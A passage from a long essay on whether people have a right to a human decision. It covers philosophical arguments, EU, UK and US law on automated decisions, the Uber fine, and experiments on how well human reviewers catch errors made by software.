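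In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later connect the idea to mercy, which they think a humane legal system needs and nobody can automate. Their view has some merit. A programmer could write a rule that takes a year off the sentence of anyone who cares for a disabled parent, but the shorter sentence would then be what the rule requires. The machine could also take a year off at random, but that would not be mercy either. A judge shows mercy when she gives someone a lighter sentence than she would be justified in giving, for reasons that nobody had to write down in advance.

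A judge who has to imagine herself in the defendant's place will find this easier with some defendants than with others. She may be more merciful to a student from her old university than to a man from a housing estate she has never visited. Defenders of mercy have to show that it does enough good to make up for this unfairness. They are more likely to succeed with prison sentences, where a rigid rule can take years of someone's life, than with parking fines, where the council can publish a list of exemptions and cancel an occasional fine on appeal.

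### Room for the unusual case

People may also want a human judge because they fear that a machine will treat them like everyone else. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, propose a right that addresses this fear. An authority should not assume that a data-driven rule suits a particular person, however accurate the rule is on average. It should apply the rule only after taking care to check that the person is not an exception, and it should take more care when the decision could do more harm.

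They compare this with the death penalty. Some American states once made it automatic for certain crimes, which led many juries to refuse to convict murderers. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime before imposing a death sentence.

The right is to a careful decision, which may not be a correct one. If a court tossed a coin to decide whether to jail someone, it would wrong him even if it happened to get the answer right. The right therefore helps a defendant who can't disprove a forecast of how he would have behaved, because he can still show that the court took too little care.

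For Cen and Raghavan, this care means that the authority has to consider how much harm the decision could do, how much information about the person the rule uses, and how uncertain the result is. More information doesn't always reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the sentencing program compares the robber with 5,000 earlier robbers. If every new yes-or-no fact about him halves the number of men who match, nine facts leave about ten men, too few to support much of a conclusion. Other uncertainty will remain however much data the program has, because the man's future depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether he finds work. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of locking up a newborn for life because of a prediction that it will commit murder, which no amount of data available at birth could justify.

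None of this requires a person to make the decision. Cen and Raghavan say that the decision-maker may be "a machine or machine-aided human". A program could calculate the uncertainty of its forecast and add time to a prison sentence only when that uncertainty is very low, and it might do this more reliably than a judge who trusts her instincts. For the parking fine, they would accept very brief consideration, which could be a check of the photograph and a box where the driver can explain. For the prison sentence, the right might forbid extra years based on any forecast, including a judge's.

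They do see one advantage in people, who can consider a fact that nobody planned for. Most programs in 2022 accepted only a fixed set of inputs, so a program couldn't consider the robber's voluntary work if the form had no space for it. Language models can now read a letter in the defendant's own words, which removes much of this advantage, although a model may still give the letter the wrong weight.

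The right would also shift some of the burden of proof to the authority. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected an appeal by Eric Loomis, whose judge had consulted a secret commercial risk score before sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. The court reasoned that Loomis could have denied or explained the information behind the score. Cen and Raghavan object that he would have had to check the program's training data to do this properly. They would require the authority to show in advance that it had weighed the harm against the uncertainty.

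Their article also describes a harm that can occur even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten buy the same program and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, the chance is one in five. Each employer is as accurate as before, but some good applicants now can't get a job with any of them. Similarly, a robber would gain nothing from appealing to a higher court that used the same sentencing program on the same facts. This is a good reason to have a different decision-maker at the next stage, either a person or an independently designed machine.

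### A right to a good machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) found no general justification for such a right. He considered the overall accuracy of decisions, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, complaints that machines don't reason or treat people as individuals, and wider harm to society. He concluded that people would usually do better with a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision", although Susienka names him as an advocate of a right to a human decision.

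He also thinks human and machine decisions differ less sharply than they seem to. People make choices when they design a program, so he sees the dispute as mostly about when people take part.

Statisticians call a score calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens, so that about 60% of people with a score of 60% reoffend. A right to calibration would be valuable, because a defendant could challenge a program that gave 60% to a group in which only 40% reoffend. But a useful right would also have to require that the score distinguish between people. If 30% of robbers reoffend, a program that gives every robber a score of 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the judge identify which of them are dangerous.

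For the parking fine, most drivers need something like Huq's right. They want a camera that reads plates and times correctly, and a court that can make the council prove it. The prison sentence is different because it is only partly a prediction. The judge also has to decide how serious the robbery was and what punishment it deserves, and those decisions have no observable outcome against which to calibrate a score. Huq limits his claim in a similar way. He thinks machines suit decisions that come up in large numbers and have enough past data to learn from, including forecasts in bail and sentencing, and that this excludes much of what courts now settle at trial.

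Insisting that people make decisions can lead to worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city stopped using it under pressure from residents and went back to relying on people, who found defective pipes far less often.

In *Robophobia*, Andrew Keane Woods argues that such choices show a widespread bias against machines. He cites studies in which patients preferred a human doctor even after researchers told them the computer was more effective, and others in which people lost faith in an algorithm after one mistake but forgave the same mistake in a person. He also points out that critics demand explanations from algorithms although judges often issue orders without giving reasons. He advises comparing a machine with the current method instead of asking whether it has flaws.

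That is good advice, but Woods doesn't always follow it. He contrasts the uproar after an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona with the silence over the 1,010 people who died that year in crashes involving human drivers. But human drivers covered far more miles, so the totals are weak evidence of which kind of driver is safer.

Calling the preference a bias also assumes that people want only the best result. Woods accepts that some patients may simply value a doctor's warmth, which could make human doctors the better choice for them. A patient who believes, against the evidence, that the human doctor is more accurate is mistaken, but one who knows the figures and still wants to hear a cancer diagnosis from a person may not be. Proof of the machine's accuracy doesn't refute Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who accept that machines may decide better, or Susienka, who argues that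 something would be missing even if they did.

### Who answers for the machine's mistakes

If a program gives the robber two years too many, it may be hard to find anyone to blame. This is usually called a responsibility gap, which occurs when an automated system causes harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. Danaher (2022) explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people normally trace a machine's fault to its designer, or sometimes to its owner or operator, because they control how it works. Matthias argued that this stops making sense when a machine learns from experience and does things that nobody programmed. In his view, society would have to give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody was responsible. In 2007 Sparrow, the critic of the God Machine,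 used a version of this argument against autonomous weapons.

A European Commission report on driverless vehicles distinguishes several things that may be missing after a harm, including someone to explain it, someone to blame and someone to pay for it. The council can give a wrongly fined driver nearly everything he needs by refunding his £70 and explaining the error. A legislature could also require the state to compensate the robber and a minister to answer questions about the program, but there may still be nobody who deserves blame.

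Many philosophers reply that people remain to blame for choosing to rely on the machine. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) compare them to a drunk driver, who may have had no control over the car when it crashed but chose to drink. The reply is convincing when ministers bought a program without testing it or ignored complaints about it. There was no responsibility gap in Robodebt, for example, because officials chose the averaging method and kept using it after a tribunal explained why it was unlawful.

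The reply is weaker if officials tested the program thoroughly and it then made a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, thinks there is still no gap, because if nobody deserves blame, no blame is missing. People already accept this with human judges. If a careful judge gives a sentence that turns out to be too long, the defendant can appeal, but hardly anyone would say the judge had done wrong. The program therefore removes less blame than it first seems to. But the robber no longer has a person who decided his sentence and can explain it to him.

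### Sparing officials the burden

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome when people face tragic choices, in which any decision leaves an obligation unmet. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients must fail one of them, and may feel guilty for years. She could pass the choice to a colleague, but then the colleague would carry the guilt. If Danaher is right that current machines feel nothing, a machine could make the choice without suffering. This would spare people the guilt only if they also stopped blaming whoever handed the choice to the machine.

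The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that responsibility can disappear in this way. He thinks hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that choosing a good way to settle a question can be blameless even if the outcome is painful, as when two farmers take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. He also thinks that managers who make a tragic choice themselves don't deserve blame. If so, people could stop blaming them without buying a machine, and the machine's real advantage would be sparing the managers guilt.

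Unlike a parking fine, a prison sentence sometimes involves a tragic choice. A robber may be the only parent of a small child, so that any sentence long enough for the crime will harm the child. Danaher suggests that a machine making tragic choices should sometimes keep its reasoning obscure, because people would feel the burden of the choice again if they saw exactly what it had traded off. His argument suits sentencing poorly, because the robber needs that reasoning to appeal.

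Danaher accepts that companies and governments could pretend a choice was tragic to escape blame. He wants open discussion before anyone hands a decision to a machine, and suggests that an insurance fund could compensate people the machine harms. He also worries that people who delegate too much will lose the ability to make moral decisions. His argument therefore covers only some hard choices, and only machines that people have good reason to trust.

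Mainz and colleagues propose a benefit of automation that doesn't depend on tragedy or guilt. They imagine a government that can use either officials or an AI system to decide who gets financial aid, and both make the same number and kinds of mistakes. They argue that the government has some reason to choose the AI system, because being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. An official who turns someone away out of prejudice may face blame or lose his job, and they think his life goes worse even if nobody finds out.

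To support this, they imagine a parent whose daughter Anna has died in a fight with Dora. One of them attacked the other, who only defended herself. Even if nobody else will ever know who started it, the parent would hope that it wasn't Anna. Most people would probably agree, so having done wrong does seem bad apart from its consequences.

One objection is that automating decisions also takes away officials' chance to be responsible for right ones. Mainz and colleagues reply that wrong decisions can matter more than right ones, and that some officials will be wrong most of the time. If a right decision is worth +10 to the official and a wrong one −10, an official who gets four decisions in ten right averages −2 per decision. Nobody is responsible for the machine's decisions, so each counts as zero, which is better than the official's average.

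People come out ahead on the same sum once they are right more than half the time. An official who gets nine decisions in ten right averages +8. The machine would do better than him only if a wrong decision counted more than nine times as heavily as a right one. A racist rejection may count that heavily, but it is hard to believe that an honest mistake about someone's income does, since it may not be wrongdoing at all.

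This defence of machines also offers nothing to the people who apply for aid. Persson and Savulescu justified the God Machine by the victims it would save, but here there are as many victims with the machine as without it. Mainz and colleagues say their reason is only one among many. It could decide the matter if everything else were equal, but a person who has wrongly lost his benefits would probably care more about having someone to answer for the mistake.

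### When the machine is better

The case for human judges is weaker if a program makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that judges give 100 of every 1,000 robbers a sentence that is clearly too long, and the program does so to only 60. Keeping the judges means that 40 more people spend too long in prison. Recognition is valuable, but many of those 40 would presumably give it up to go home a year earlier. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option and asks people to be honest about what they are giving up. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make a firmer claim, that people should keep some decisions even if machines become better at them by every practical measure. To defend that claim, they would have to explain why being judged by a fellow citizen is worth the extra time in prison for those 40 people.

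A court might be able to use both the program and a judge. The program's sentence would be an upper limit, and the judge, after hearing the robber, would impose that sentence or a shorter one. No more than 60 in 1,000 robbers would then get a sentence that was too long, and a judge would still have to face each robber and could show mercy. Some sentences would be too short, and judges would probably be more lenient with some kinds of people than with others, so the court would need to track whose sentences were shortened. The arrangement also depends on judges considering each case rather than simply signing what the program proposes.

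A parking fine doesn't need to be issued by a person. If a camera is more accurate than a warden, drivers lose nothing important when it replaces the warden, provided they can still explain an emergency to a person or system that can cancel the fine.

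## Legal rights to contest a decision and to have a person review it

A driver who can explain an emergency still needs someone who is required to listen, and several legislatures have tried to guarantee one. France began in 1978 by barring judges from basing a ruling about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. The European Union adopted a broader protection in 1995 and rewrote it as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

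### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It covers profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. Decisions made without profiling can also fall under the article.

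Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a company cannot escape the rule by paying someone to click "approve". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. If an official does that and then follows the software's advice, the decision is the official's own and Article 22 does not apply, however much the software influenced it.

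Cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble lists automatic refusal of online credit and online recruitment without human involvement as examples of "similarly significant" effects. The regulators look for a decision that seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time or excludes them from something. Most targeted advertising does not meet this standard.

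Organisations may still automate such decisions in three situations: if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, the article requires only that this law contain "suitable measures" to protect the person. According to the preamble, these should include human intervention, but legislators have more freedom to design safeguards for the state's automated decisions than a bank has for its loan decisions.

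The man who drove his wife to hospital depends on that freedom. The 2018 guidelines give a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making, which would become profiling if the size of the fine depended on a record of the driver's habits. But the GDPR does not cover police work on offences. A companion directive does, and it allows an automated decision with adverse legal effects only if a law authorises it and guarantees at least human intervention. The directive's binding text does not mention contesting the decision, so he needs the ordinary right of appeal in his own country to do that.

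### Whose decision it is

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was concerned that otherwise the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have had no duty to do so. The court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban with exceptions, so people are protected even if they never invoke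 it.

The reasoning also applies outside credit, for example to a city that orders speed limiters for drivers with high risk scores. If an official signs each order but almost always follows the score, the score would probably count as the decision, and the company that produced it might be accountable to the driver.

The judgment does not give a figure for "strongly". A lender that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores would surely meet that standard, but one that refuses 55 might not. An applicant knows only about her own refusal, while the lender has the records that would show how often it refuses people with low scores.

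### An explanation someone can argue with

A right to contest a score is of little use to someone who does not know what produced it. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, a business data company. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court ruled that the company had not given her enough information, but the authorities in Vienna would not enforce the ruling.

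The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against her right to the information. Austria could not simply exclude trade secrets from access.

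Knowing which recorded facts led to a decision can help a person contest it. Suppose a company refuses anyone who scores below 600, and an applicant scores 560. The formula subtracts 30 points for each late payment and adds 10 for each year at the same address. If the company tells her that she would have scored 620 without the two late payments on her file, she can reply that they were the previous tenant's. From the formula alone, she might not have learned that her file contained any late payments.

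But the company could also have told her, correctly, that it would have accepted her after four more years at her address, which would have given her nothing to dispute. There is usually more than one change that would reverse a refusal, and the organisation defending the decision chooses which to mention. The court's test is therefore most useful if the person can also see the data itself.

### The Uber drivers

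Four Uber drivers challenged the company in the Netherlands under Article 22 after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud and it deactivated their accounts. In three of the cases, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The drivers did not have to prove that the human review was a formality, which would have been nearly impossible from outside the company.

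In a related case, six drivers asked for their data and for information about how Uber's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, an Indian competitor, to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 for automating driver suspensions. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European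 base in Amsterdam.

The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. It treated all of these as automated decisions because of what the CNIL calls a "complete absence of human intervention". It also treated them as significant, because drivers cannot earn money from rides while their accounts are blocked. Even a temporary suspension can therefore be a significant automated decision. According to the authority's statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, Uber also failed to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions.

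Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, so a court may still reduce or annul it. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber says it stopped the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the rating-based deactivations in 2022, and that people now review suspensions and drivers can dispute them. If so, the complaint or the publicity may have led Uber to change the system long before it was fined.

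The decision came six years after the complaint, and the fine goes to the state. Drivers who want compensation for lost earnings have to claim it separately and may have to prove what they would have earned.

### Article 22 under revision

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The changes have not yet been adopted. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected the European Parliament to settle its position in February. The two institutions then have to negotiate a common text.

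The Commission wanted to replace a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that an organisation "may" make them under the same three exceptions. The June draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves back towards the present wording. It again begins with the person's right, and it keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision.

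But the draft's preamble still contains a change to the contract exception. At present, an organisation will struggle to argue that automation was necessary if a person could do the job equally well. Under the new wording, the fact that a person could have made the decision would not prevent a company from automating it. For example, if a platform has 200 drivers and its manager could check every suspension in an afternoon, that now counts against the platform, but it would not under the new wording.

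Turki reports that a study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposals to four past workplace cases and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position. That seems right about the first decision, which software could have made more freely. The drivers would still have had a right to contest it, and Uber would still have had to provide someone able to change it.

Another Commission proposal may matter more in practice. It would let organisations refuse a request for personal data if the person is abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The study warns that an employer could use this against a worker who is collecting evidence for a dispute. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against the dentist. The Council's June draft concentrates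 on abusive intentions that the organisation can demonstrate, and its examples include people who offer to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. It also mentions requests intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". Employers facing a lawsuit would try to rely on that phrase, and a worker refused his data on that ground would still have the right to contest a decision but wouldn't be able to understand it.

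### Other laws on automated decisions

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by machine on almost any lawful ground, though decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can specify by regulation what that phrase covers, so a government could reduce the number of decisions that carry these rights without passing a new Act.

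California's privacy regulations cover businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. These businesses must comply from January 2027. People can generally opt out before the decision, but a business does not have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. To count as a human decision-maker, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

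In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which restricts how far employers can rely on software when they discipline or dismiss someone. He had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would reach harmless tools. That bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software for these decisions and required a human reviewer to gather other evidence, such as managers' evaluations and interviews with witnesses.

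Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, before the original took effect. The new law covers adverse decisions that software materially influenced, so a company can't avoid it just by having an employee make the final choice. But the affected person has a right to human reconsideration only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable.

People who work through platforms such as Uber have the strongest rights. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, a person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that software made or supported, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. It may not punish reviewers for overriding the software. Ponce Del Castillo, one of the two researchers behind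 the trade union study, warns in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (2026) that changes to the GDPR could still weaken these rights, because the directive relies on the GDPR's definitions and workers use both laws to obtain evidence.

The EU's AI Act mainly imposes duties on the organisations that build and use AI. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess benefit claims or job applicants, it requires overseers who can understand, override and stop the system, and who are aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in a decision that harmed them, but the Act gives them no right to a new decision. The main high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them when it adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on 29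 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*).

| Law | What triggers the right | What the person may demand | Who counts as a human reviewer | Who enforces it |
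|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, a way to contest; an explanation under Article 15 | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers the relevant data | Data protection authorities and courts |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, a way to contest | Someone whose involvement is "meaningful", which ministers can define further | The data protection regulator and courts |
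| California's privacy regulations | Software that replaces human decisions in listed fields | An opt-out or a human appeal; information about how the software was used | Someone who can interpret the output, weighs other information and can change the decision | The state privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An adverse decision that software materially influenced, in listed fields | Correction of wrong data; human reconsideration where commercially reasonable | Someone who can meaningfully reconsider the decision | The state attorney general |
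| Platform Work Directive | A decision about a platform worker that software made or supported | Reasons, a contact person, a review within two weeks | Someone with the competence, training and authority to override the software | Data protection and labour authorities, and courts |
| AI Act | A harmful decision based on a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main reasons | An overseer with competence, training and authority | Market surveillance authorities |

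### A car that will not start

All these laws are written for cases where somebody has decided something about a person. A refused loan is clearly such a case, but it is much less clear whether a device that stops someone from driving is one.

Suppose the EU required an alcohol lock in every new car, and one wrongly prevented a sober nurse from starting hers. After SCHUFA, the lack of a formal decision might not defeat her claim, since the court accepted that calculating a score could be a decision. The lock measured her breath and blocked the car on that basis, without any human involvement.

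Her first difficulty is knowing whom to complain to. The GDPR places its duties on whoever determines why and how to use personal data. If the car takes the reading, compares it with the limit and deletes it, the manufacturer never receives any data. It could argue that it sold her the car and has made no decisions about her since.

She would also have to show that the effect was significant. Missing one shift might not be enough, but losing her job because of it might be. For the man whose wife is in labour, the same refusal could be far more serious. The law would therefore treat identical refusals differently, depending on facts the lock could not detect.

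Even if she won on both points, the lock would fall under the exception for decisions authorised by law, because EU law requires it. Her safeguards would then be those written into that law. Human intervention would also come too late unless the law required someone to be available at once with the power to release the car, so an override would help her more than Article 22.

A speed limiter falls even further outside these laws. It compares the car's speed with the road's limit, whoever is driving, so it does not assess the driver and may not need any data about him. The California and Colorado laws would not apply either, because driving is not one of the fields they list. The AI Act leaves car safety technology largely to the rules on vehicle approval, including the 2019 regulation that requires speed assistance.

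An order to fit a speed limiter to one driver's car is a decision about him. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR or the equivalent rule for police would apply if software alone made the order. The driver could then contest the order before the authority installed the device, though he would have no separate right to contest each occasion when it slowed him down. This works fairly well if the order is wrong, but if the order is right and the limiter uses an outdated map, he needs a remedy for the device's errors.

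### A blocked upload

A copyright filter is an intermediate case. A platform that blocks a video acts on the account of one identifiable user. The Dutch authority's reasoning about Uber drivers suggests that the block could be significant if the user makes a living from their videos, but it probably isn't if they share clips with a few friends.

A user whose upload is blocked rarely needs to prove that the block seriously affected him or was a decision in the sense of Article 22, because other European laws give him rights based on the block itself. The copyright directive's complaints procedure, one of the safeguards in case C-401/19, gives him human review. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, also covers other kinds of removal. Under that act, the platform must give the user reasons for a restriction, including whether it used automated means, and must let him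 complain free of charge for six months. It may not decide the complaint solely by automated means.

Legislators could do the same for cars by requiring the device to tell the driver what it measured, keep the record that Rich proposed, and give the address of someone who must answer complaints. These duties would have to apply every time the device blocks a driver, because its designers can't know which refusals will turn out to be serious.

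### What the rights leave out

Even when a right clearly applies, it may not cover everything an appellant needs. Article 22 of the GDPR does not require a decision to be put on hold while someone contests it. The Platform Work Directive requires the platform to give its reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect, but a suspended driver may still be unable to work while contesting the decision.

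Most of these laws also define who the reviewer must be in more detail than what the reviewer must consider. The hospital driver might get a reviewer with full authority who considers only whether the car was speeding. California's test comes closest to preventing this because it requires the reviewer to analyse any other relevant information. But the California regulations cover businesses, not states that fine drivers or run benefits schemes.

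The rights also belong to individuals, so one person's successful challenge does not oblige the company to reopen everyone else's case. Data protection authorities can order wider changes, as the Dutch authority could in principle have done for all of Uber's European drivers, but they must first learn of the problem. An association complained on behalf of the 170 French drivers, but people who don't know that software turned them down are unlikely to complain.

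None of the laws gives people the enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine that Huq wanted. The AI Act comes closest because it requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but regulators enforce it, and an individual who doubts a system's accuracy can only send them a complaint. The other laws mostly rely on reviewers to catch mistakes. They require reviewers to have authority, and some also require training, but a company could comply with reviewers who look at every case and almost never disagree with the software.

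## Whether human review corrects mistakes, and what a challenger needs

A reviewer who almost never disagrees with the software may be working with good software, or may be approving everything. To find out which, researchers give people recommendations known to be wrong and count how many they accept. Researchers also have to count the correct recommendations that people reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every mistake.

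### Reviewers and planted errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. An AI had supposedly copied the figures from tables in company reports, but the researchers had chosen them and made some wrong. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of those that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction between two ways of measuring emissions from electricity.

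A wrong speed limit in a camera's settings is like the typing mistake, because a reviewer can check it by comparing two numbers. An officer who has to decide whether a program applied the right legal test faces the harder kind of task, which most participants failed.

Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. An office that makes reviewers write reasons only when they overrule the software gives them a similar incentive to agree. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though the bonus was only 75 pence. Participants who distrusted AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

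Experts don't necessarily do better at catching errors. For *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited 12 people in Taiwan with degrees and teaching experience to rate teaching videos, first alone and then with scores from an AI judge. The researchers changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. The raters objected to 44% of the 26 planted errors and to 10% of the correct scores. At those rates, if 50 decisions in 1,000 were wrong, reviewers would catch 22 of them and object to 95 correct ones. Rating a video is partly a matter of taste, though, so reviewers may do better when checking facts.

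Wrong advice can also lead people to abandon a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, their revised estimate crossed the important threshold, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make the switches from right to wrong more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

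Other people make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to wrong advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. That experiment covered only advice that people could see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias also makes people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, which is harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts them to check.

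### A court with four minutes per case

The most encouraging recent experiment concerns real court files. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant doesn't respond, an American court can give the company a default judgment without a trial, but staff must first check that the company's papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4% they found a defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and in another 10% the amount was too high. Court lawyers spend about four minutes on each case, and only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond.

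The researchers then trained 66 law students to do the checks and gave half of them an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended a decision and linked it to the supporting passage in the file. Students with the assistant rejected 82% of the cases with a fatal defect, compared with 73% for the others. They also wrongly rejected fewer sound cases (9%, compared with 18%) and worked about a quarter faster. They sometimes accepted a mistake by the AI that unaided students avoided, but they caught most of its mistakes.

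Only 11 of the reviewed files had a fatal defect, so the 82% and 73% are rough estimates. The students also had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist that court staff lack. But the design may explain why the students did better than the raters in Taiwan. A student could open the page, look at the date of the last payment and see whether the assistant was right. That takes less effort than finding the date in about 55 pages and doesn't require trusting the assistant.

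### Green's objection, and what researchers have found since

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies algorithms in government, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, so the policies give governments an excuse to use faulty software. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works and submit it for public approval.

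Green had already tested the idea with Yiling Chen in 2019 by asking participants to predict how defendants would behave before trial. Later accounts differ on whether seeing a risk score improved the predictions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that people who saw the score predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the score itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score didn't improve their accuracy. Both report that the score affected Black and white defendants differently.

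Some later findings support Green. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave AI advice on hiring and lending decisions to 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, which is when a reviewer is most useful.

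But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine relied on online workers with no stake in the answer, for example people guessing whether a stranger would reoffend. Green's claim that people can't do the checking is therefore too general, since the Los Angeles students mostly could. But his demand for evidence is stronger, because reviewers' performance varies so much with the task that an agency can't assume its own reviewers are good.

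### What successful appeals don't show

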